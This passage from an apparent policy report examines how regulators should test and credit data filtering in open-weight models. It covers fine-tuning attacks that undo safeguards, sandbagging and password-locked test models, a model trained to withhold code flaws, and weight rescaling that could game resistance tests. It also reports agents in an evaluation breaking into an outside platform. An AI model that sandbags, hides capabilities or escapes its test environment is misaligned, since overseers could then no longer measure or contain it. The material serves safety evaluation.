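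The most important omission for a regulator considering credit is that the researchers did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed, which they acknowledge might have increased its capabilities further. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut back biology texts in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology, even though gpt-oss had seen about half as much biology text in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, and suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the text back. But the two models are not otherwise identical, and a general cut in biology text differs from the removal of specific hazardous documents, so the study is evidence of found inability at a stated budget.

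The comparisons are also out of date. By July 2026, developers were measuring new open-weight models against Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wallace and colleagues had found that the best models performed well below expert attackers in cybersecurity. But in April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. A regulator could reuse OpenAI's method but would need new results.

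### A newer and less demanding study

The American company Thinking Machines ran a comparable study for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released on 15 July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. The fine-tuned models gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in the same fields.

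This attack was weaker than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines only trained its models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at the dangerous work. Neither the company's post nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes scores or a training budget for the fine-tuned versions, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the elicitation was.

The company based its decision mainly on whether Inkling added risk beyond other downloadable models, though it acknowledged that matching them was not enough. It did not ask for credit for a designed inability, and it treats removing dangerous knowledge through data filtering as an open research question.

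Inkling's training also illustrates why a regulator should test the finished system. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. If a developer filtered its pretraining documents and then trained on another model's output, that output could reintroduce some of the removed knowledge.

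### Testing the testers

An attack may fail because the model lacks the capability or because the testers aren't skilled enough to elicit it. A regulator can test their skill by giving them a model with a hidden capability and measuring how much of it they recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could measure the full capability with the password, then try to recover it without one. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

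Recovery was less reliable when the examples were poor. Examples from a weaker model often left the locked model well short of its full ability. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a way to score answers. It often worked for code but did badly on mathematics when the locked model started from very weak answers. These weaknesses seriously limit tests of very capable models, because human testers may be unable to write good examples of work they cannot do themselves.

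*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on this idea, run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose to hide their true ability. A second team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

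The testers did much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. This weakness matters less for a decision about credit, because the regulator mainly needs to know how capable the model can become.

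However, password-locked models may be too easy a check. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, using a model that finds flaws in computer code but does not report those that a weaker model would probably miss. They trained it to resist both persuasive prompts and fine-tuning. The table gives the share of hard-to-find flaws that each model reported.

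| Elicitation method | Original model | Password-locked model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| One worked example in the prompt | 81% | 14% | 0% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 75% | 3% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of prompting by the weaker model | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| 64 training steps on ordinary chat | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| 16 training steps on chat in pirate English | 29% | 42% | 3% |
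| 2 training steps on the weaker model's answers about code | 24% | 61% | 8% |

A regulator could express the testers' success as the share of the hidden capability that they recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score before) / (known full score − score before)

The best method recovered about 86% of the password-locked model's hidden performance but only 11% of the hardened model's, counting the original model's score of 71% as full recovery. Testers who had practised only on password-locked models could be badly overconfident.

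The original model, which was never locked, is a useful control. Ordinary chat training cut its scores from 71% to 32%, so some of the low scores after training reflect damage done by the attack. Testers should therefore try each method on an unlocked model before treating a low score as a sign of inability.

The hardened model could still be broken. After 512 steps of ordinary chat training, eight times as many as in the table, it reported 40% of the hard flaws. Its hardening also failed soon after two steps of training on the weaker model's answers. Finke and colleagues did not let the testers see the model's written reasoning, although anyone with the weights could read it. In that reasoning, the model usually named the flaw it was about to withhold.

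Newer methods try to work without good examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) begins the model's answer for it, which partly restores a hidden skill. It then compares the model's internal activity with and without this help to find the components involved. The researchers tested a password-locked model and a version strengthened with circuit breaking, and assumed that the tester did not know the password.

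All these checks use models that still have the capability. A model with filtered training data may never have had it, so the testers need to be good at teaching capabilities as well as uncovering hidden ones. A regulator could check their teaching skill with a model trained without a harmless subject, such as Spanish, which Shilov and colleagues removed in their experiments. The regulator would keep secret the smallest amount of resources known to be enough to teach the model that subject, then compare it with the amount the testers used. If a team used ten times as much, its results on the real model would need a correspondingly large safety margin.

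### What trials with people add

Even a skilled team using automated tests cannot establish how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, because that person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a beginner with o3 could do the experiments.

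Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

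Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, although chance could plausibly explain the difference. The AI group also got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

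*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger gain for work at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the average score on a virology troubleshooting test rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The two studies differed in more than their setting, but together they suggest that a large gain on written tasks may bring a much smaller gain at the bench.

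The laboratory trial does not prove that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the data were compatible with AI making completion anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. If 6% of people finish without help, a standard formula gives about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. That is nearly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial also ended in August 2025, so it does not cover the more capable models released since.

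A study can cost less if it evaluates only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and tests whether AI significantly improves non-experts' plans compared with public tools alone. It measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. This distinction matters because a filtered model might be unable to write a plan but still be good at correcting one. Judging plans is faster than running a laboratory study, but it doesn't test the manual work at which most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

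To measure what a filter contributes, a trial would need three groups of novices: one with the filtered model, one with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and one with only the internet. For an open-weight release, the first group should receive the filtered model after experts have attacked it, because a skilled team could publish the attacked version for anyone to use.

### The hazard of the test

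A strong test can create the danger it is meant to measure. To test gpt-oss, OpenAI had to build a version that did not refuse and was better at biology. It did not release those weights, and Wallace and colleagues published only a general account of the training. A regulator that requires such tests should also require testers to protect the modified weights and specialist training data from theft, and to delete them when the regulator no longer needs them.

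The model may also act outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside platform, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

Containment conflicts with the need to test a complete system. An attacker's agent would have search and a live internet connection, but a test agent with that connection could escape through it. Testers can substitute a stored copy of the web and a simulated network, and keep a separate means of stopping the agents. These restrictions weaken elicitation, and a model that fails with the stored copy might have succeeded with the live web. Testers should therefore report the restrictions with the results.

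For the most dangerous cases, AI testers could adopt the nuclear industry's compromise of testing at partial power or one component at a time. They could use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, or attack a simulated power grid. The developer would then have to justify applying the result to the real hazard.

### Staged release and prototype plants

A company can learn some things about a system only when many people use it. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a limited group using the model on the company's servers, to monitored public use, and possibly to open weights. The company can offer a fine-tuning service before it releases the weights, because it can monitor users while they train the model and can withdraw their access. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

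Like the NRC's restrictions on a prototype plant, this limits the harm if the safety claim is wrong and allows the developer to correct mistakes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this withdrawal with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed.

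Staged release is a weaker test in other ways. Engineers tested EBR-II by deliberately switching off the cooling, but vetted users mostly do ordinary work. Months without misuse among approved security researchers would reveal little about what a determined attacker could do. To turn a stage into a test, the developer would have to recruit some users to attack the model, give them fine-tuning access, and record what they spent and achieved. Even then, an attacker with the weights could work unobserved and for longer, and could modify the model in ways the service does not allow.

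The stages also need conditions for advancing, like those for lifting the restrictions on a nuclear prototype. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should allow or prevent a model's move to the next stage, though it plans to publish more detailed criteria. A regulator could require those criteria before the first users get access, when the developer has less reason to adjust them to fit the results.

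The time available also differs greatly. A nuclear prototype period may last for years, but Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026, said it would release the weights after testing, and released them on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). AI developers have some reason to move faster, since defenders learn less from a model that newer ones have surpassed.

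## How large a fine-tuning attack the model must withstand

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep training it until their money runs out. Testers have to stop at some point, and a regulator that grants credit for a filter has to decide where. A limit of 10,000 training steps does not by itself determine how demanding the test is, because that also depends on what each step costs, what text the attacker has and how well the attacker chooses the method.

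### What to count

| Unit | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of times the training program adjusts the weights | One step can involve four short questions or thousands of words |
| Tokens | Amount of text the model trains on | Counts repeated and useless text like any other |
| Arithmetic operations | Computing work | Leaves out the cost of data and skill |
| Money | What the attacker pays | Prices fall, and some attackers have free or stolen computing |
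| Expert hours | Skilled labour | Falls sharply once someone publishes the method |
| Access to data | Which texts the attacker can obtain | Hard to express as a number |

Published attacks are difficult to compare because researchers mostly report their length in steps, and the size of a step varies. In the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack, a step covered up to 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens. When Rosati and colleagues attacked two of the same models, a step covered four exam questions. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but the total can include repeated text. The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack came from two passes through the same papers, so only about 150 million tokens were distinct text.

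Arithmetic operations make it possible to compare an attack with the original training. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token: about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. For the *Deep Ignorance* attack, this gives:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

By the same rule, pretraining on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so the attack used about 0.06% as much computing as pretraining.

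That much computing is cheap, since the attack took only about 34 processor-hours on Nvidia H200s. This would cost about $50 at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, or about $100 at twice that price. This agrees with the estimate of "tens of dollars" in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Even an attack that used the whole 10% margin in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues would cost only $9,000 to $18,000 on a model this small.

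### Whether data is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. But they argue that good data may be much harder to get. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on the datasets and questions for the benchmark, which is the basis of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. From this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work. Truly dangerous data could be even harder to assemble.

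If the data cost $20,000 and the computing cost $50, the computing would be about a quarter of 1% of the total, and doubling the number of steps would barely change the attacker's bill. A developer that reported only steps or operations would then leave out almost all of the recovery cost.

*Deep Ignorance* provides some support for the data argument, since the scientific papers made better attack data than the documents flagged by the filter. However, the $200,000 also paid for exam questions and non-biology material, so it is a poor guide to the price of a collection of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the success of the attack is not well understood.

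An attacker can also save money on training material. The classifiers that developers use to find and remove hazardous documents can help an attacker collect them. Another AI model might write some of the material. If one group publishes a good collection, other groups can use it for free.

A regulator should give the testers the best data that the specified attacker could plausibly obtain, then measure how much more effort the attack takes. The developer could argue for adding the effort of obtaining the data if it has evidence that real attackers would need to make that effort. If the testers use poor data and the attack fails, nobody can tell whether the model resisted it or the data was inadequate.

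### The same model, learning at a different speed

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that filtering makes the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant at all. Their argument starts from the fact that an attacker can change a language model's weights to make it learn faster or slower without changing any of its outputs.

When a language model reads a passage, its attention heads determine which earlier words matter for the current one. Each head computes a "query" for the current word and a "key" for each earlier word, then multiplies the query by each key. Only the product affects the result. If the query is 3 and the key is 4, the product is 12. Multiplying the query by 8 and dividing the key by 8 gives 24 and 0.5, and their product is still 12. Someone can do this to every attention head in one pass over the weights, with no data or training, and the model will give the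 same answers as before, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Training behaves differently, however, because plain gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The query is now eight times larger, so a small change to the key it multiplies has eight times the effect on the product. Gradient descent therefore makes the change to the key eight times larger, and each unit of that change also has eight times the effect. In terms of the original model, the keys learn 64 times faster and the queries 64 times slower. Whether this helps the attacker depends on the model, but the attacker can easily try several scalings.

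Two copies of a model with different scalings contain the same information and get the same results on knowledge tests. Any certification based on those tests must hold for both copies, so it can guarantee only as much resistance to fine-tuning as the faster-learning copy has.

The choice of learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, can also make a model seem more resistant to fine-tuning than it is. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues built fourteen versions of a small classifier on top of a language model. All fourteen behaved identically, and their output revealed nothing about the topic of a news article. At the same learning rate, the full-scale version recovered the skill after a median of one step, while a version at a hundredth of that scale did not recover it within 500. Raising the learning rate 10,000-fold would make the slow version follow exactly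 the same path as the fast one, so its apparent resistance came entirely from the testers' choice of learning rate.

### Recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing all the relevant information does not guarantee even two steps of resistance. The proof uses a tiny model with a single weight, *a*. The input *X* is either +1 or −1, the right answer is *X*, and the model's answer is *aX*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it always answers 0, which contains no information about the right answer.

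The model's error on any example is ½(*a* − 1)². At the start, *a* = 0, so the error is ½ and its slope is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, which reduces the error to zero.

The example also applies to data filtering. The developer can add a separate weight for a useful task and train it only on safe data, leaving *a* at zero. The filter has then kept out all the dangerous data, but an attacker still needs only one step.

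Real language models are much more complex than this. The tiny model recovers at once because its input already contains the answer and training only has to make the model use it, whereas a filtered language model may have to learn thousands of facts that were not in its training data. Rosati and colleagues also give the opposite example, a model in which two weights multiply each other and both start at zero. That model contains no information about the answer either, but gradient descent never changes it. The examples show that a model can recover instantly or never after perfect removal. A developer therefore needs some further reason to expect slow recovery, such as evidence about what the model's remaining knowledge makes easy to learn.

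The order of training can also matter. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model on a fixed amount of material for a target task and varied when the model saw it during other training. Recovery tended to be faster when the material came later. Documents that a filter misses late in training may therefore do more damage than those it misses early, though nobody has yet tested this with hazardous documents.

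### The rescaled Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues tested the argument on two real models, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model and the one with the strict filter. They fine-tuned each on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio, in 293 steps of plain gradient descent, and held out 100 questions for a final test. They ran each model with its original weights and with one rescaling.

| Model | Query multiplier | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
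|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered twin | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strict filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strict filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than its unfiltered twin. After rescaling, it did as well as the twin on the training questions. A different rescaling made the unfiltered twin learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to be scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance once the tester accounts for scaling.

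That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The models scored nearly the same, 69.3% and 68.9%, on questions they had just trained on, so those scores partly reflect memorised answers. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed about 60% of the original gap of nearly 15 points, leaving the filtered model 6 points behind. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so both the remaining gap and the improvement from rescaling could be due to chance.

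The three runs behind each average differed only in the order of the questions. Rosati and colleagues also used a single learning rate and plain gradient descent, for which their theory of rescaling holds exactly. Rescaling could have a different effect with methods that adjust the step size for each weight, such as Adam, which many developers use. The attack also included the easily guessed questions that O'Brien and colleagues had discarded, so some of the improvement may come from learning to guess better.

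The most serious gap is that Rosati and colleagues ran the filtered model at a scaling that made it faster, but ran the twin only at its original scaling and at one that made it slower. The twin might also have had a faster setting. Suppose the best rescaling let it reach 60% in 60 steps. The filtered model would still take about twice as long, so the filter would still have contributed something. By their own argument, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model, so a fair comparison needs the fastest version of each.

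The experiment matters to regulators because an attacker needs almost no resources to apply this treatment, and it made a large difference in at least some runs. A developer could also use it to pass a badly designed test, by slowing an unfiltered model's fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. Testers should therefore try several scalings and learning rates on both the filtered model and its twin. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously describe their result as a limit on certifying a model by information alone, rather than a verdict on whether filtering is useful.

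### Why a fixed attack can rank methods but not certify one

A standard attack is still useful for comparing safeguards. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied one to models treated with different unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 50 hazardous documents, a little over 60 steps. The table shows how much accuracy the models regained on hazardous questions about biology and cyberattacks.

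| Effect of unlearning on the model | Number of models | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any internal change | 3 | Less than 1 point |
| Large change, mostly around the hazardous subject | 5 | 6 to 30 points |
| Severe damage to general ability | 3 | 0 to about 1 point |

The first group regained almost nothing because it had lost almost nothing, and the last had become too damaged to answer questions on any subject. A regulator that looked only at the last column would be misled into preferring these two groups. A test of recovery therefore has to report the score before the attack, the score afterwards and the model's general ability. General ability matters because a useless model is a failure for the developer that released it as well as for the attacker.

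Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately used a small attack. They write that a stronger one would recover more from every model, and they claim only to have ranked the models at one attack size. Even that ranking may not hold under a larger attack, because two safeguards that look very different after 60 steps can look the same after several thousand.

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) shows how misleading a small attack budget can be. The study tested three versions of an image generator that developers had tried to stop from producing sexual images. Three automated methods searched for prompts that would get round the safeguard, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

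| Unlearning method | Attack success with 100 queries | Average success with 10,000 queries | Highest success with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

All three safeguards looked perfect after 100 queries, but two of them failed most of the time after 10,000. Attack success was still rising at the largest budget, and repeated runs with different random choices disagreed more as the budget grew. The experiment used prompts rather than fine-tuning, so its percentages do not apply to filtered language models, but testers of those models face the same problem because they also see results only up to the budget they test.

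Mansi and colleagues propose a statistical certificate in place of a plain success rate. They sample many variations on the forbidden concept, count how often it reappears, allow for errors in the software that recognises it, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate. The limits averaged 16.2% above the success rates from ordinary attacks. A regulator could adapt the idea for systems that people can reach only through prompts. But the certificate applies only to variations drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and it doesn't cover attacks that retrain the model.

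### Attackers who adapt

A safeguard's designer usually has a particular attack in mind. An attacker who has the weights can study the safeguard and choose a different attack, or continue the same one for longer.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested the second possibility. They reviewed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and built six of them into four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some of the defences train the model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights. Others simulate a short attack during training, or are designed to make a successful attack destroy the model's general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers. They ran each attack for 3,375 steps at three learning rates and measured harmfulness throughout on a scale from 0 to 1.

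All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version, so it made little difference which defence the model had or whether it had one.

The one combination that held was the defence VAA on the model Zephyr. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr even before the attack began. In some other combinations, harmfulness rose while general ability fell, which leaves the attacker with a less useful model. Each combination was run only once, and Zloczower and colleagues point out that their own attack was finite too, so VAA might have failed if the attack had continued.

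These defences mostly try to keep a model from complying with harmful requests. They do not remove knowledge by filtering the pretraining data, so the results do not establish that filtering fails in the same way. More generally, though, a defence's success in a test can depend on the details of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues overcame these defences by changing only the attack's length. They also cite earlier work in which another team overturned the reported success of two defences by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data.

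Developers of defences have responded by simulating longer attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method that simulates many steps of malicious fine-tuning and then trains the model to behave safely despite the resulting change in its weights. The paper reports that the method works across model sizes and types of attack. This is encouraging, but Zloczower and colleagues did not test PATCHER. Their main objection, that the developer must fix the length of the simulated attack before release while the attacker chooses the length of the real one afterwards, also applies to it.

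Against a filter, an adaptive attacker would probably look for better data, tune the learning rate, rescale the weights or supply the missing facts in the prompt. Testers should be free to do all of these. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a check from older research on adversarial attacks, which involves doubling the length of the attack and seeing whether it becomes more successful. If it does, the test has not found the model's limit. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the test has found the limit, because success may rise again in a longer attack.

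### Letting the regulator specify the attacker

A test that could always run longer needs a limit set from outside the experiment. Nuclear security has such a limit, the *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to repel. It has been in the NRC's rules since 1979, and the agency reviews it regularly. The operator designs its defences to withstand the threat that the regulator sets.

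The version in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a determined and violent assault by people with military training. The attackers may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many, and may use stealth or deception. According to the Federal Register (2007), operators must defend against such attackers "with high assurance".

A regulator might define the attacker as a team of three machine-learning engineers and two virologists with six months, $100,000 for computing, every published paper on the subject and a copy of the model's weights. At $50 a run, half of the computing budget would pay for about 1,000 attacks the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The team would probably do best to split the money between a few very long attacks and many shorter ones with different data, learning rates and scalings. Defining the attacker this way lets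 the testers choose the attacks, whereas under a rule of "10,000 steps" the developer would know exactly which attack to prepare for.

The history of the design basis threat also shows that a standard can underestimate attackers. In the 1990s, the NRC's threat consisted of three attackers and one insider who gave them information but did not take part, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. This rested on the assumptions that intelligence agencies would detect any larger plot and that terrorists did not want to die. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 people in four teams, all prepared to die. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the NRC's 2007 rule explicitly covered attackers willing to kill or be killed, and added cyberattacks and bombs carried by boat.

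The NRC limits the threat that operators must defend against. A 2006 NRC voting record describes this threat as the attackers that private guards should "reasonably" have to defend against. A 1967 rule also excuses operators from defending against attacks that usually only a foreign military could carry out. GAO's 2006 report *Nuclear Power Plants* criticised the NRC for seeking feedback on its draft definition of the threat in a way that gave the appearance of industry influence. It also criticised the commissioners for changing that definition without criteria for what a private force could reasonably handle.

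An AI regulator would face the same temptation to choose an attacker that developers already know how to stop. The limit has at least some justification at a nuclear plant, because police and soldiers are responsible for threats the guards can't handle. Nobody has a comparable role once an open-weight model is on an attacker's own computers. The regulator should therefore base the budget on what attackers can do. If no existing filter can withstand an attack with that budget, the regulator should refuse credit for an open-weight release rather than lower the budget.

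Nuclear operators can hire more guards when the threat changes, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot strengthen copies that people have already downloaded. Its test therefore has to account for the attackers expected several years from now. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the regulator can test it against today's attackers and repeat the test later.

### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

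Computer security has a way to combine time, skill and equipment without converting everything into money. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and network devices. Evaluators rate each attack by its *attack potential*, the total effort it requires. They assign points for the time, expertise, equipment and secret knowledge of the product that the attack requires, and for how hard it is to get access to the product.

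In the general version of the scheme, an attack that takes no more than a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes up to a month scores 4. A proficient attacker adds 3 points, and a team of experts in different fields adds 8. A total of 9 or less means an attacker with only basic potential could succeed. The higher levels are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24). A product passes at its chosen level if evaluators find no workable attack that an attacker at that level could carry out.

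The scheme was not written for language models, and the following scores are only an illustration. They compare someone who already has the *Deep Ignorance* attack data with a team that must first collect it.

| Factor | Attacker who has the data | Team that must collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | One proficient person: 3 | Experts in two fields: 8 |
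| Secret knowledge of the model | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Access to the model | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 7 (basic) | 16 (moderate) |

Collecting the data moves the attack up two levels, while doubling the training steps would add at most a point. The scores therefore reflect the attacker's main difficulties better than a count of steps does. Publishing the weights removes any points for access.

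Smart card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. An AI regulator would need the same distinction, since an attack might score 16 points for effort when the first team develops it, but only 7 for anyone who uses that team's published data. For an open-weight model, the lower score better indicates how many people could eventually carry out the attack.

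Adding up the points treats a month of work as roughly equivalent to a certain amount of expertise, which may be wrong for AI. The total can also look more exact than the judgements behind it. The scheme is most useful for making those judgements explicit, so that a developer and a regulator can find out whether they disagree about skill, time or data.

### Comparing recovery with the attacker's next best route

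A regulator could require only that recovery cost more than the attacker's cheapest alternative, without choosing a particular attacker. Someone who wants help with dangerous virology could also hire an expert, study the literature or use a different model. If one of these would provide the same help for $30,000, raising the cost of recovery from $40,000 to $300,000 gives no extra protection against that person, who would choose the $30,000 route either way.

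This rule makes economic sense and prevents a regulator from demanding endless resistance. It also draws attention to routes that a fine-tuning test leaves out, such as putting the missing text in the filtered model's prompt. That route costs more if the model is bad at finding the right text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and that researchers had not directly tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a field are also worse at searching it. If they are, a filter would make this route more expensive too.

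The alternatives to fine-tuning the model vary between attackers and change over time. A state laboratory already employs virologists, so its next best route costs little, while a novice may have no realistic alternative however much they spend. A regulator that based the requirement for every attacker on the laboratory's cost would accept filters far too weak to stop the novice.

The rule also shares the main weakness of judging a model by its added help, which is that the result depends on what other companies release. A filter that raises the recovery cost to $20,000 fails when the cheapest alternative costs $30,000, but passes as soon as someone releases an unfiltered model that gives the same help for $500. There may then be little reason to block the filtered model's release, but its filter still doesn't justify relaxing another safeguard.

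The next best route is therefore more useful for limiting what a regulator demands than for setting the pass mark. A regulator could specify the attacker, test the model at that attacker's full budget, and require it to stay below the danger level. If the developer could show that every relevant attacker has a cheaper route that no regulator can close, making the model more resistant would be wasted effort. Where that route is another company's badly protected model, the regulator should deal with that model instead of lowering the standard for everyone else.

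## Whether results carry over to larger models and later versions

A test result applies to the model the testers attacked, but a regulator usually has to decide about a different one. Researchers can afford to train many filtered models and unfiltered twins only at small sizes. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, while Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion, about 140 times as many. Developers also keep changing their models after testing them. A standard for credit must therefore specify when small-scale results apply to a large model and how long any result stays valid.

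### Token-level filtering at increasing sizes

In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published evidence that filtering works better on larger models. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. Their filter picks out individual tokens rather than whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data contained no medical tokens, and about half of the text that a document filter would have discarded was not medical.

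They tried two versions. With masking, the model can read the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, document filtering was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, and token removal by a factor of more than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance.

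The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart, using whichever learning rate reached that point fastest. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Shilov and colleagues had found a larger advantage for document filtering over RMU, a factor of six or seven. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every filter resists fine-tuning much better than unlearning does.

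Roland and colleagues found a similar trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and a fixed attack of about half a million tokens restored less of the missing ability in larger models. But the larger models had also trained on more data, so the attack's tokens were a smaller fraction of their training data. An attacker would also have no reason to stop at half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and they warn that they have not verified the trend at the scale of the most capable models.

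Several conditions could change as a developer scales up. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became about ten times less effective if it started 40% of the way through training, so a developer that filters only the last stage of a large run can't rely on results from small runs filtered from the start. Small labelling errors also weakened the filter considerably. The models that labelled the data were far more capable than the models being trained, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

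### Protein models trained without viruses

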